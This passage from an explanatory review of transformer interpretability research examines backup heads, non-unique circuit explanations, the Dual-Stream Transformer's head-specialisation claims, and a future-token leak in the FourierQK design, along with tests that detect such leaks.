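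They also proved that a backup head can be impossible to identify in the intact model, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as a head that does nothing.

Some apparent backups may not be dormant at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that, as the researchers weaken and then reverse the signal from an important component, the contribution $E$ of a later one tends to follow a straight line instead of staying flat and then rising:

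$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is at normal strength, 0 when it is removed and −1 when it is reversed. The baseline $b$ and the slope $\gamma$ are fixed for each component. With $b=1$ and $\gamma=-2$, for example, the component contributes −1 in the normal model and 1 after the signal is removed, so an ablation would make it look like a backup that had just switched on.

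Across four language models, 68 of the 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* had concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. The straight line explains many cases, but the researchers chose the components partly because their outputs corresponded to words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

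Researchers may need to remove many heads together to disable a function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much a model benefits from seeing a random block of text repeated. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction patterns destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this benefit, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a community of 443 heads destroyed 97.1%, while ablating the same number of other heads destroyed 2.9%. But that community contains 43% of the model's heads, so the result is poor evidence that the function depends on only a few.

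### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect measurements may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that make XOR true.

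Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also tested two algorithms by intervening on the network, and both matched it perfectly, at a combined total of 159 possible locations. The number of circuits exaggerates the disagreement, since adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they describe different computations and the interventions didn't distinguish them.

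Widening the networks' hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn many functions together, which may rule out some interpretations, but they also have vastly more components.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models too. It tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

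Attention patterns are not a reliable guide to the algorithm a model uses. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can close brackets in the right order, as in "[()]", while attending equally to every token, though one might expect it to attend to the brackets that are still open. Each closed pair cancels out in the average, which leaves information about the open brackets for the rest of the network to use. Small transformers trained on the task and forced to attend this way were more than 99% accurate.

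They also trained ordinary two-layer models from 40 random starting points. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed from one another nearly as much as random patterns do. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model encoded position, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

Letting the first layer pass on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket made the patterns much more consistent, reducing the difference between runs to 0.24. But the patterns changed again when Wen and colleagues changed how that layer encoded the same information, and most still didn't track the open brackets. A new architecture could therefore give researchers similar-looking heads in every training run, which would be useful, but the consistency may reflect a design choice rather than the only way to do the task.

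Their proof about weights is more general. Two transformers that compute different functions can contain the same weight matrix, so we can't determine what a whole model does from any measurement of one matrix, including its singular values.

The components that carry a function can also vary between training runs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. All had learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Transferring this information from one input to another in more than 90% of cases required a minimum of two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

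### Which claims about function can survive

Researchers can still make firm claims about what happens when they change a model. Suppose that they find one group of heads for copying names and another for making verbs agree. They ablate both groups, restore one at a time, and measure how many percentage points of accuracy return. These are invented results for two architectures:

| Group restored | Ordinary model: copying | Ordinary model: agreement | New model: copying | New model: agreement |
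|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 60 | 55 | 62 | 4 |
| Agreement heads | 50 | 58 | 5 | 60 |

The two groups could be completely different heads in both models, with equally distinct attention patterns, but they have different functions only in the new model. In the ordinary model, the copying heads help with agreement almost as much as with copying, so the labels describe how the researchers found the heads rather than what the heads do.

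The result for the new model would hold even if a third group could also restore copying, because it describes the effect of restoring these particular heads. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation needs only to predict or control behaviour and doesn't have to be unique. Researchers who hold this view could say that these heads are enough to restore copying but not agreement. They couldn't say that these are the only copying heads, or that the model uses one particular algorithm.

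Functional disentanglement is a stricter claim because backup heads count against it. If three separate groups of five heads can each support copying, the function is spread over fifteen heads. To show that a new architecture avoids this, researchers would have to remove the main heads and search for backups in several training runs of both architectures.

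## Does forcing heads apart make a language model easier to interpret?

Backup heads can take over because every head in an ordinary transformer writes to the same residual stream, which any later component can read. The Dual-Stream Transformer, which Kerce and Fox published in March 2026, restricts where each component can write and how freely heads can exchange information. It predicts text slightly worse than an unrestricted model, so its appeal depends on how much easier it is to interpret.

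### Two streams and separate segments

The design splits the residual stream into two vectors, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the vector for the input token, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the multilayer perceptrons add to it. Queries, keys and perceptrons use the sum, but the values, which determine what a head copies, use only the token stream. In a stricter version the token stream stays frozen, so heads copy from the original token vectors and write to the context stream instead.

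Each head also has its own segment of the stream. With 8 heads and a stream of 512 numbers, each segment has 64 numbers. The mixing type determines how the value and output matrices can combine segments.

| Mixing | What a head's segment can receive | Weights in one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any linear combination of the numbers in the same segment | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Whole segments, each multiplied by one number and added together | 64 |
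| Dense | Any linear combination of all the numbers | 262,144 |

Suppose two heads have the segments (1, 2) and (10, 20). Independent mixing can turn the first segment into (2, 1), but can't bring in anything from the second. Kronecker mixing can add half of the second segment to the first, giving (6, 12), but can't swap the numbers within a segment. Dense mixing can do both. So Kronecker mixing can't do everything that independent mixing can, contrary to Kerce and Fox, who describe the three types as steps on a scale.

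The restrictions apply only to what a head copies. Queries and keys use dense mixing in every version, so where a head attends can depend on anything in the stream, including the output of other heads.

### What the separation costs

Kerce and Fox trained small models on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. These are the validation losses, with the corresponding perplexities:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in perceptrons | Loss | Perplexity |
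|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 11.9 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 13.7 |

The fully independent model's loss is 8% higher, which means its perplexity is 22% higher. Reporting the increase as a percentage of the loss makes it look small.

The dense baseline in this table already has two streams, according to the paper's description. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The table shows the recommended Kronecker version with a loss 0.06 nats higher than the dense baseline's. If the two increases add, its loss is about 0.15 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's.

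A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), does include an ordinary transformer. Kerce and Fox trained frozen-stream models on simple children's stories. Independent attention raised the loss from 1.81 to 1.91, and full independence raised it to 2.10. Some of the increase may be due to size, because the restricted models had 18.5 and 13.4 million parameters, compared with 22.2 million for the ordinary one.

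The losses in the first paper are also hard to reconcile. In the table above, a Kronecker model with a 4,000-token vocabulary and three passes through the training data has a loss of 2.48. In the paper's experiment on the number of heads, models with the same mixing, vocabulary and number of passes have losses between 2.80 and 2.86. The one with six heads has a loss of 2.84, which is 0.36 nats higher than the loss in the table. That difference is six times the increase in loss that the paper reports for Kronecker mixing. Similarly, a frozen-stream Kronecker model with an 8,000-token vocabulary has a loss of 2.66 in one place and 1.84 in another.

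Kerce and Fox don't explain these differences. The main text describes a base model with 6 heads and 516 dimensions, while the appendix gives 8 heads and 512. The appendix also reprints the four losses above as results for the frozen version. The experiment on the number of heads supposedly kept the width at 512, which doesn't divide evenly among 6 or 12 heads. Comparisons within one table may still be sound if its models were trained the same way, but a difference between tables could have many causes.

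### Narrow attention raises the specialisation score

To measure specialisation, Kerce and Fox average each head's attention pattern over many texts and compare the averages $a_i$ using cosine distance. For $H$ heads, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|}\right)$$

The score is 0 if all the patterns are the same and 1 if no two heads attend to any of the same positions. As the number of heads increased from 4 to 16, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.85. Kerce and Fox conclude that the heads came to perform more distinct operations.

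The entropy of the attention patterns fell at the same time, from 3.2 to 2.1, so the heads were reading fewer tokens. That alone raises the score. Suppose each head picks $k$ of $N$ positions at random and gives each a weight of $1/k$. Two heads then share $k^2/N$ positions on average. Each shared position adds $1/k^2$ to the dot product, which therefore averages $1/N$. Both patterns have a length of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the expected cosine similarity is $(1/N)/(1/k) = k/N$ and the expected distance is

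$$1-\frac{k}{N}$$

Two heads that each read 20 of 40 positions, picked at random, would have an average distance of 0.5. If they each read only 5, still picked at random, the average would be 0.875.

Attention spread evenly over $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$ nats, so assuming the reported entropies are in nats, we can convert them into an equivalent number of tokens. The last column uses $N=42$, chosen to match the first row.

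| Heads | Entropy | Equivalent tokens | Reported score | Score for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 18.2 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 13.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Random choice reproduces most of the increase, so the score could have doubled without any change in how the heads divide their work. The real heads don't necessarily choose at random, though, and $N$ is a fitted number (the training texts were up to 512 tokens long). Comparing the real heads with synthetic ones of the same entropy would show how much of the increase is left to explain.

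The experiment also has no dense models, so the increase may be unrelated to restricted mixing. An ordinary transformer might show the same trend when its heads become smaller and more numerous. Narrow attention also doesn't require isolated heads. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took existing models with up to 7 billion parameters and cut their attention connections to about 0.4% of the original number while keeping the same pretraining loss.

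Averaging over texts can also hide differences between heads. A head that finds the noun for each pronoun attends to a different position in every text, so its average attention pattern is spread over many positions. Two such heads could do quite different jobs but have nearly the same average pattern and score close to 0.

### The best head for pronouns

Kerce and Fox also measured how often a pronoun's largest attention weight in each head falls on the noun it refers to. In the model with independent attention, this happened 48.3% of the time for head 3 in layer 4, compared with 25–30% across the heads of the dense model.

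The companion paper lists the same head with the same score, so the two papers probably describe the same result. But the companion paper also reports that the ordinary transformer's best head reached 46.9%, whereas the first paper compared the other model's best head with typical heads in the ordinary transformer. The remaining gap is 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the 3.4 points that each of the 29 test cases is worth.

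With 36 heads tested on so few cases, the best head can also easily score high by luck. If every head independently had a 30% chance of being right on each case, the best one would get at least 14 of the 29 right (48.3%) about two-thirds of the time. Real heads vary more than this and aren't independent, but neither paper reports testing the chosen head on new sentences or repeating the training with other seeds.

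Kerce and Fox argue in the companion paper that where the best heads are matters more than the top score. The new model's five best heads are all in layers 3 and 4, and the heads with the same numbers in the ordinary model score only 5–13%. But head numbers are arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no relation to head 3 in another. The comparison again sets heads chosen for their high scores against heads that weren't. It is better to compare how many heads score above 30%, which is 12 in the new model and 7 in the ordinary one. If these heads do resolve pronouns, the new model spreads the job over more heads, which is the opposite of functional disentanglement.

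Neither paper reports ablating head 3 by itself to see whether the model still continues the text as if it had understood the pronoun. The companion paper does ablate a group of "recency heads", whose attention to a noun changes most when the noun moves closer to the pronoun. Kerce and Fox set these heads' outputs to zero on sentences such as "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it", where "it" should mean the key. They then measured the change in how much more attention the model gave to the tool than to the container. They express this change as Cohen's $d$, which divides the average change by the spread between cases.

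| Model | Heads silenced | Preference before | Preference after | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attention | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | −0.158 |
| Fully independent | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | −0.672 |

For the ordinary transformer, $d$ was −0.298. Kerce and Fox conclude that the model with independent attention lost its ability to use position but kept its ability to use meaning. Yet that model's preference for the tool, tiny to begin with, fell by 86%, compared with 66% in the fully independent model. The largest effect size came from the model with the most isolated heads, although the paper's summary attributes it to "entangled baselines".

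The choice of heads also makes the result harder to interpret. Head 3 in layer 4, the best pronoun head, ranks second of 36 in the paper's map of position dependence, so it was silenced along with the other recency heads. Most of the silenced heads were in the last two layers, so they had few later attention patterns to affect. That could make $d$ small even if the heads matter a great deal for the model's output.

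### Sharpened attention and missing streams

In another experiment in the Dual-Stream paper, Kerce and Fox multiply every attention score by a factor $\alpha$ before softmax. When $\alpha$ is 4, weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08 become about 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 and 0.00. When $\alpha$ is 16, most heads put nearly all their weight on one token. Kerce and Fox reason that a model that depends on blending many tokens should then fail, while one that has learned to pick out individual tokens should keep working.

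| Frozen-stream model | Loss at $\alpha=1$ | Loss at $\alpha=16$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker attention | 1.84 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent attention | 1.87 | 2.38 | 27% |

All three models kept working, including the dense one, so the result doesn't depend on separating the heads. The model with independent heads did worst. Kronecker mixing did best by a small margin, and Kerce and Fox suggest that its heads can compensate for each other's bad selections. If so, this would help the model but hinder a researcher who ablates heads. The experiment also lacks a positive control, a model known to rely on blending, so it's unclear how large an increase would count as failure.

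The researchers also removed one stream at a time from a trained Kronecker model with a loss of 2.85. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36%, and setting the context stream to zero raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with the vectors of random words raised it by 28%. (The paper says that random words did more damage than zeros, but its numbers show less.)

These results show that the model uses both streams, but not that either stream contains something a person could recognise. Deleting an arbitrary half of an ordinary residual stream would probably do damage too. Without the token stream, the model's perplexity was still 49, far better than guessing among thousands of tokens, so the context stream must contain a good deal of information about the tokens. The architecture controls which component writes to each stream but not what it writes, so the perceptrons,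 which read both streams, can write token information to the context stream.

A follow-up experiment in Kerce (2026), *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, gives some evidence on whether separate streams lead to separate functions. Kerce trained two frozen-stream models with dense mixing between heads, one on next-token predictions from every layer and the other only on its final prediction. In the second model, removing two heads from the last layer changed the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.05 percentage points on 50 pronoun puzzles, so these heads had no visible function there despite the separate streams. Kerce attributes the small effect to compensation by other components, but only one perceptron comes after the last layer's attention, so the heads may have mattered little.

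The extra training seemed to produce larger effects. On a capitalisation task, removing the same pair of heads lowered performance by 11.4% in the first model and 2.1% in the second, although a chart in the same paper gives 2.7% and 0.7%. The task had only eight test cases. The paper's most striking figure is an effect 23 times larger on the pronoun puzzles. It comes from dividing an average of 1.15 by an average of 0.05, and the confidence intervals for both averages include zero.

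### Separation by construction

The architecture of these models guarantees some separation between heads, whatever the models learn. With independent mixing, for example, each head's output goes to its own segment, so the outputs of two heads can't overlap. An untrained network would therefore pass a test for overlap as well as a trained one.

Such a test provides little information about what the heads do. In the invented model B, both heads do the same mix of work, each writing 0.45 for "Anna" and 0.35 for "Ben". With separate segments, the first head writes (0.45, 0.35, 0, 0) and the second writes (0, 0, 0.45, 0.35). The cosine distance between these outputs is 1, the value for unrelated vectors, even though both heads still do the same job and the later layers can still add the two segments together.

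The imposed separation is also limited. In every version except the fully independent one, the perceptrons take all the segments as input together and mix them in the context stream. The next layer's queries and keys are computed from that mixture, so one head's output can change where every later head attends. Ablating a single head can therefore affect many functions in the new architecture, as it can in the old one.

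### Training heads to differ

Developers can also penalise similarity between heads during training, without changing the architecture. Li, Tu and colleagues tried this before the Dual-Stream Transformer, in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018). They tested three penalties on Chinese–English translation, for similarity in the heads' values, the positions they attend to, and their outputs. In the next table, higher scores mean that the heads differ more.

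| Penalty on | Difference in values | Difference in positions | Difference in outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 | 24.13 |
| Values | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 | 24.64 |
| Positions | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 | 24.42 |
| Outputs | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 24.78 |

The penalty on positions raised the position score about thirtyfold and left the other two scores unchanged. The heads attended to different words, but their outputs were no more different than before, and the gain in translation was the smallest of the three. Someone who measured only attention patterns would have judged this model by far the most specialised.

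The scores for values and outputs are each $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads. As Li and colleagues print the formula, the pairs include each head with itself, which always has a similarity of 1, so eight perpendicular heads would score $e^{-1/8}=0.88$. Li and colleagues instead interpret a score near 1 as meaning that the outputs are nearly perpendicular. By the printed formula, the heads in the ordinary model were already unrelated on average, and the penalties apparently pushed them to point slightly away from each other.

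All three penalties improved translation, so making heads differ can help performance. But the experiments didn't test what any head did, and a model can often satisfy a penalty without dividing the work differently among its heads. Suppose two heads attend to the same name. If an earlier layer has already copied that name into a neighbouring word's representation, one head could attend to that word instead. The two heads' attention patterns would no longer overlap, but both would still pass on the same information.

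A penalty on weights is even easier to satisfy. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) penalizes similarity between the heads' parameter matrices. Two heads can satisfy this penalty and still behave identically, because only the product of the query and key matrices affects where a head attends, and different matrices can have the same product. When training directly rewards a measure, a high value mainly shows that the training worked, so evidence about what the heads do has to come from a different test.

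### What the design gains

The Dual-Stream Transformer makes it easier to see what an attention head copies. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at the word "key" in layer 5 may contain information from many other words, so knowing that a head attends to it doesn't show what the head copies. With a frozen token stream, the head can copy only from the original vector for "key". If the value and output matrices also leave the segments unchanged, as they do in the companion paper's design, the attention pattern shows exactly what the head copies, though not what later components do with that information.

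Without freezing, independent attention also restricts each piece of copied content to a known path. Whatever head 3 copies in layer 5 comes from the third segment of some token's original vector, possibly moved by head 3 in earlier layers. A researcher tracing this content can ignore the other heads' values and outputs, but not their influence on which tokens head 3 attends to.

Kronecker mixing allows more routes but gives each one an explicit weight. A model with six heads has 36 of these weights in each value or output matrix. Kerce and Fox plot them and find that the strongest reach about 3.5 in the last layers, with head 0 acting as a hub. A large weight doesn't prove that a route matters, since the segment it multiplies may contain little of use. But a researcher can set that one weight to zero and leave every other route intact, which is a much cleaner intervention than removing a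 whole head. Kerce and Fox report no such experiment.

Such an experiment could show whether the higher loss brings any benefit. Researchers would remove important heads and routes from both the new model and a dense one and compare the effects on the same list of functions. As a control, they could remove random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* does. If removing a head from the new model damaged fewer functions than removing a comparable head from the dense one, that would be good evidence for the new design.

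## How can the performance gain be checked and the comparison made fair?

In July 2026 Athanasios Zeris published FourierQK, a design that seemed to predict text far better than an ordinary transformer and to learn recognisable scales of language. It filters each head's queries and keys by frequency before the head compares them. Zeris tested it on a small file of Shakespeare, using models with at most 6 million parameters that predict one character at a time. A version with four learned frequencies lowered the validation loss from about 1.475 to 0.309 nats per character, a reduction of 79%. Its learned periods were 49, 27, 10 and 6 characters, which Zeris interpreted as scales running from paragraphs down to words.

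The gain almost certainly comes from a leak, which means that the model can see some of the text it is supposed to predict.

### How the filter lets in the future

FourierQK calculates its attention scores in this order:

1. Compute a query and a key at each of the 256 positions in a passage, as usual.
2. Apply a Fourier transform along the passage. The strength of each wave is a sum over all 256 positions.
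3. Multiply the waves by the filter's weights, for example keeping only those near one frequency.
4. Transform the result back into one filtered query and one filtered key per position.
5. Compare queries with keys, and apply the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones.

The mask comes too late, because step 2 has already mixed later characters into every query and key. For a passage of $T$ characters, the filtered query is

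$$\tilde q(i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\kappa(i-t)\,q(t)$$

where $\kappa$ is the inverse transform of the filter's weights and distances wrap around at the ends. If the weights are real numbers and treat both directions equally, $\kappa(\tau)=\kappa(-\tau)$, so the next character counts as much as the previous one.

For a passage of eight characters and a filter that keeps only the wave with one cycle, $\kappa(\tau)=0.25\cos(2\pi\tau/8)$. The filtered query contains 0.25 of the current character's query, 0.18 of the previous one and 0.18 of the next one. Because distances wrap around, the filtered query at the first position also contains 0.18 of the last character's query.

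A head can use a trace of the next character in its filtered query without breaking the mask. Suppose the model has read "to be or not to b" and has to predict "e". The filtered query contains a trace of the coming "e", so the head can attend to the "e" in the first "be" and copy it. In a passage of 256 characters, most of the common letters have already appeared, so a head can often do this.

In a follow-up paper, also called *FourierQK*, Zeris acknowledges that every filtered query and key contains contributions from all later positions. He now recommends the design for models like BERT, which are meant to see the whole text, and a causal filter for models that generate text. The follow-up compares several versions:

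| Version | Loss (nats per character) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.472 | 2.12 |
| Causal filters, three shapes | 1.512–1.540 | 2.18–2.22 |
| Two-sided filter, one frequency band | 0.326 | 0.47 |
| Two-sided filter, all frequencies | 0.018 | 0.03 |

All three causal filters did slightly worse than ordinary attention. Zeris suggests this is because they covered only 128 of the 256 characters, which he could test with a longer filter. But ordinary attention already reaches the whole passage, and the simpler explanation is that the gain disappeared when the leak was removed. The version with the largest leak gave the right character an average probability of about 98%, which is implausibly high for Shakespeare text it had not seen.

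The original 79% result came from code that mistakenly scaled the attention scores down twice. After Zeris corrected this, the loss of the four-frequency version fell to 0.019, and he now classifies it as leaky. He still classifies the 0.326 result as clean.

### Comparing the loss with the entropy of English

Dividing 0.326 nats by $\ln 2$ gives 0.47 bits per character. We can compare this with estimates of the entropy of English, the average uncertainty about the next character that remains even for an ideal predictor.

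*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) cites Claude Shannon's bounds of 0.6 to 1.3 bits for 100-letter sequences and Cover and King's gambling-based estimate of 1.25 to 1.35. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites about 1.22 bits from a 2019 prediction experiment in English. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a lower estimate of 0.77 for long prose, and *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* gives 0.7 ± 0.2, based on a long extrapolation. *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem* (2014) gives 1.25 bits for a text labelled SHK, apparently Shakespeare, and cites an earlier estimate of 2.13.

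The "clean" result is lower than all of these estimates, the lowest of which is around 0.7. Several of the estimates use an alphabet of only 27 symbols, whereas the Shakespeare file has 65, including capitals and punctuation, so there is more to predict.

A predictor can do better than these estimates if it has more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how many bits per character language models need to encode real text. With 100 characters of context, the results on web text were within Shannon's bounds, and they kept decreasing slowly up to about 10,000 characters. But those models had at least a billion parameters, and poetry was considerably harder for them to predict than web pages or Wikipedia. A tiny model with 256 characters of context could not reach 0.47 in the same way.

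This comparison can reveal only large leaks. FourierQK's narrowest filter had a loss of 0.840 nats (1.21 bits), which would look reasonable for English even though that filter is also two-sided.

### Why shuffled text can't rule out a leak

Zeris based the "clean" label on a different check. He scored each model on ordinary validation text and on the same characters in random order, then subtracted the loss on the ordinary text from the loss on the shuffled text. A model with access to the character it is supposed to predict should do well on both, so a small gap suggests a leak. The follow-up treats a gap above 4 as clean and one below 2 as leaky.

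The last column below adds the gap to the ordinary loss. The "four bands" rows use a filter shape called the Mexican hat.

| Version | Ordinary loss | Gap | Loss on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.47 | 5.80 | 7.27 |
| One band | 0.33 | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Four bands, with the scaling error | 0.13 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| Four bands, corrected | 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| All frequencies | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

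Giving all 65 characters equal probability would produce a loss of $\ln 65 = 4.17$. Ordinary attention has a much higher loss than that on shuffled text because it assigns high probability to characters that fit English spelling, and these are usually wrong. A large gap therefore shows that the model relies on the order of the characters, but it could also be relying on leaked information.

Suppose a leak reveals only whether the next character is a vowel. After "th" in ordinary text, that clue makes "e" very likely and lowers the loss. In shuffled text, the model still gives "e" a high probability after "th", but the next vowel could be any vowel, so the loss is high. The gap between the two losses is large, so the model passes even though the leak gave it part of the answer.

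This happened with the four-band version. With the scaling error, it passed the threshold of 4 even though its loss was equivalent to 0.19 bits per character. It failed after the correction, but its filters were two-sided both before and after, so it had access to later text in both cases.

The follow-up also claims that, for filters other than the Mexican hat type, the gap shrinks steadily as the filter covers more of the frequency range. But in its own table, the gap is 0.38 for a filter covering 15% of the range and 0.93 for one covering 74%. The same table lists the 0.326 model's leakage as "mild", while the text describes the model as clean.

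### Two tests that can detect a leak

The direct test is to change the future and see whether the past moves. Run the model on a passage $x$, replace every token after position $t$ to get $\tilde x$, and run it again. The largest change in any logit up to position $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \max_{i\le t,\;v}\,\big|z_{i,v}(x)-z_{i,v}(\tilde x)\big|$$

where $z_{i,v}$ is the logit for token $v$ at position $i$. In a causal model, $\delta_t$ is zero apart from rounding errors. In the eight-character example, changing the last query by 1 changes the first filtered query by 0.18, so FourierQK should fail.

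This test has already led to the correction of one published claim. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) revisits a design that stored surprising tokens in a cache and seemed to get better at finding details in long texts. Changing the last 8 tokens shifted the logits at the first position by 0.21, because the cache let every position read later tokens, including the answer.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding leaks. They inserted 96 faults into four models and ran each check on all of them.

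| Check | Faults detected | Faults traced to the right layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the attention mask | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle the end of the text and compare the loss on the earlier part | 71 | 0 |
| Change the last token and compare the final logits | 96 | 0 |
| Change the last token and compare every layer | 96 | 96 |
| Check whether gradients connect a prediction to later tokens | 96 | 96 |

Inspecting FourierQK's mask would not have helped either, since the mask is correct. Unlike Zeris's shuffling check, the one in this table leaves the earlier text intact. It mostly missed leaks that reached only one token ahead, because those leaks never carried information from the shuffled part into the predictions it scored.

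Kim and colleagues also found real leaks in the standard PyTorch code for two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. These models do part of their computation in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, and information from later tokens leaked back across the chunk boundaries. Correcting a few lines of code reduced the effect of later tokens on earlier outputs to exactly zero. They didn't test the faster code that the models use when certain optional software is installed.

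The first round of tests used only 48 tokens, too few to reach a second chunk, so both models would have passed. Test passages should be longer than any chunk or window in the architecture.

A result of zero can also mean that the test isn't working. Three Falcon-H1 models showed no change at earlier positions, but they also showed none at the altered position, because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every input. A positive control, such as a deliberate leak added to the same model, would expose this problem.

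Very small changes need to be compared with numerical noise. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) runs the unmodified input twice and requires both $\delta_t$ and the difference between the two runs to be at most 0.00001. Kim and colleagues instead vary the size of the disturbance, because the response to a real leak grows with the disturbance while rounding errors stay about the same.

The second test compares two ways of scoring the same text. Researchers normally give the model a whole passage and score every prediction in parallel. They can also give it only the first $t$ tokens, record the probability of token $t+1$, and repeat for each position. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses this comparison as one of its checks, because a causal model should give matching logits both ways. Token-by-token scoring takes one run per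 position, but later tokens can't leak into a prediction because the model hasn't been given them.

The comparison needs to allow for small differences. Kim and colleagues compared parallel scoring with generation that reuses stored results and found a difference of 0.000185 in a correct model, while the faults they introduced deliberately produced differences of around 10. Shortening the passage changes the periods of FourierQK's filters, so the researcher could keep the length at 256 and fill the unused positions with the same placeholder character each time.

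If the model really achieved a loss of 0.326, token-by-token scoring would give the same value. The follow-up reports neither this comparison nor the test with changed future tokens.

*Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) points out that a leak artificially lowers the training loss and makes the model behave differently in use, when the future text doesn't exist. More training runs don't reveal the problem, because every run has the same leak. The corrected one-band version scored 0.216, 0.254 and 0.239 with three seeds, and a reviewer who wrote separate code for the four-band version got 0.020, almost the same as Zeris. The result is reproducible, but it doesn't measure next-character prediction.

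### What the learned periods can tell us

The leak also undermines the interpretation of the periods. Training adjusts a filter's frequency to lower the loss, and in FourierQK a filter can lower the loss by letting in more useful information about the next character. Training can therefore settle on a period because it leaks this information well, even if the period matches nothing in the structure of the text.

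Zeris's experiments give some reason to suspect this. In one set of filters with equal bandwidth, the shuffled gap fell from 4.37 at the lowest frequency to 2.31 at the highest listed, so the choice of frequency affected the leak. Correcting the scaling error also changed the four-frequency version's average periods on the same text, from about 51, 26, 10 and 5 characters to 56, 18, 8 and 5.

The starting values matter too. In another experiment, Zeris started a learned frequency at 4 cycles per passage, a period of 64 characters. It stayed at about 4.1 cycles throughout training, so the learned period was nearly the one he had chosen. The learned width of a causal filter started at 8 characters and ended between 5 and 7, although a fixed width of 32 gave a lower loss.

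The names would be doubtful even without a leak. These models process text as characters, so a period of 49 characters covers about nine words, which is roughly a line of verse and much less than a paragraph.

Training the same architecture on random characters would be a useful control. No causal model can have an expected loss below 4.17 on new random text, so any real improvement on that figure would have to come from the leak. If the filters learned periods similar to those learned from Shakespeare, the periods would not be evidence about the structure of his text. The linguistic interpretation would be much more convincing if a causal version learned the original periods from several different starting points.

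### What to hold equal

Even without a leak, a gain can come from an unfair comparison. Both architectures should use the same training text in the same order, the same tokenizer, and the same amount of computation. They should also have similar numbers of parameters, which was not true of Kerce and Fox's restricted models.

Researchers may be unable to match both parameters and computation with a single baseline. A design that limits mixing between heads stores fewer weights, and widening it to restore the number of parameters can make it slower to train. Researchers can then use two ordinary baselines, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same training compute. If the new design beats only one, they should say which.

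The new model and the baseline should get the same number of tuning trials. Suppose ten training settings are equally good and their results differ only by chance. If the differences follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical result. A developer who tries ten settings for the new model and one for the baseline gives the new model this advantage even if its architecture is no better.

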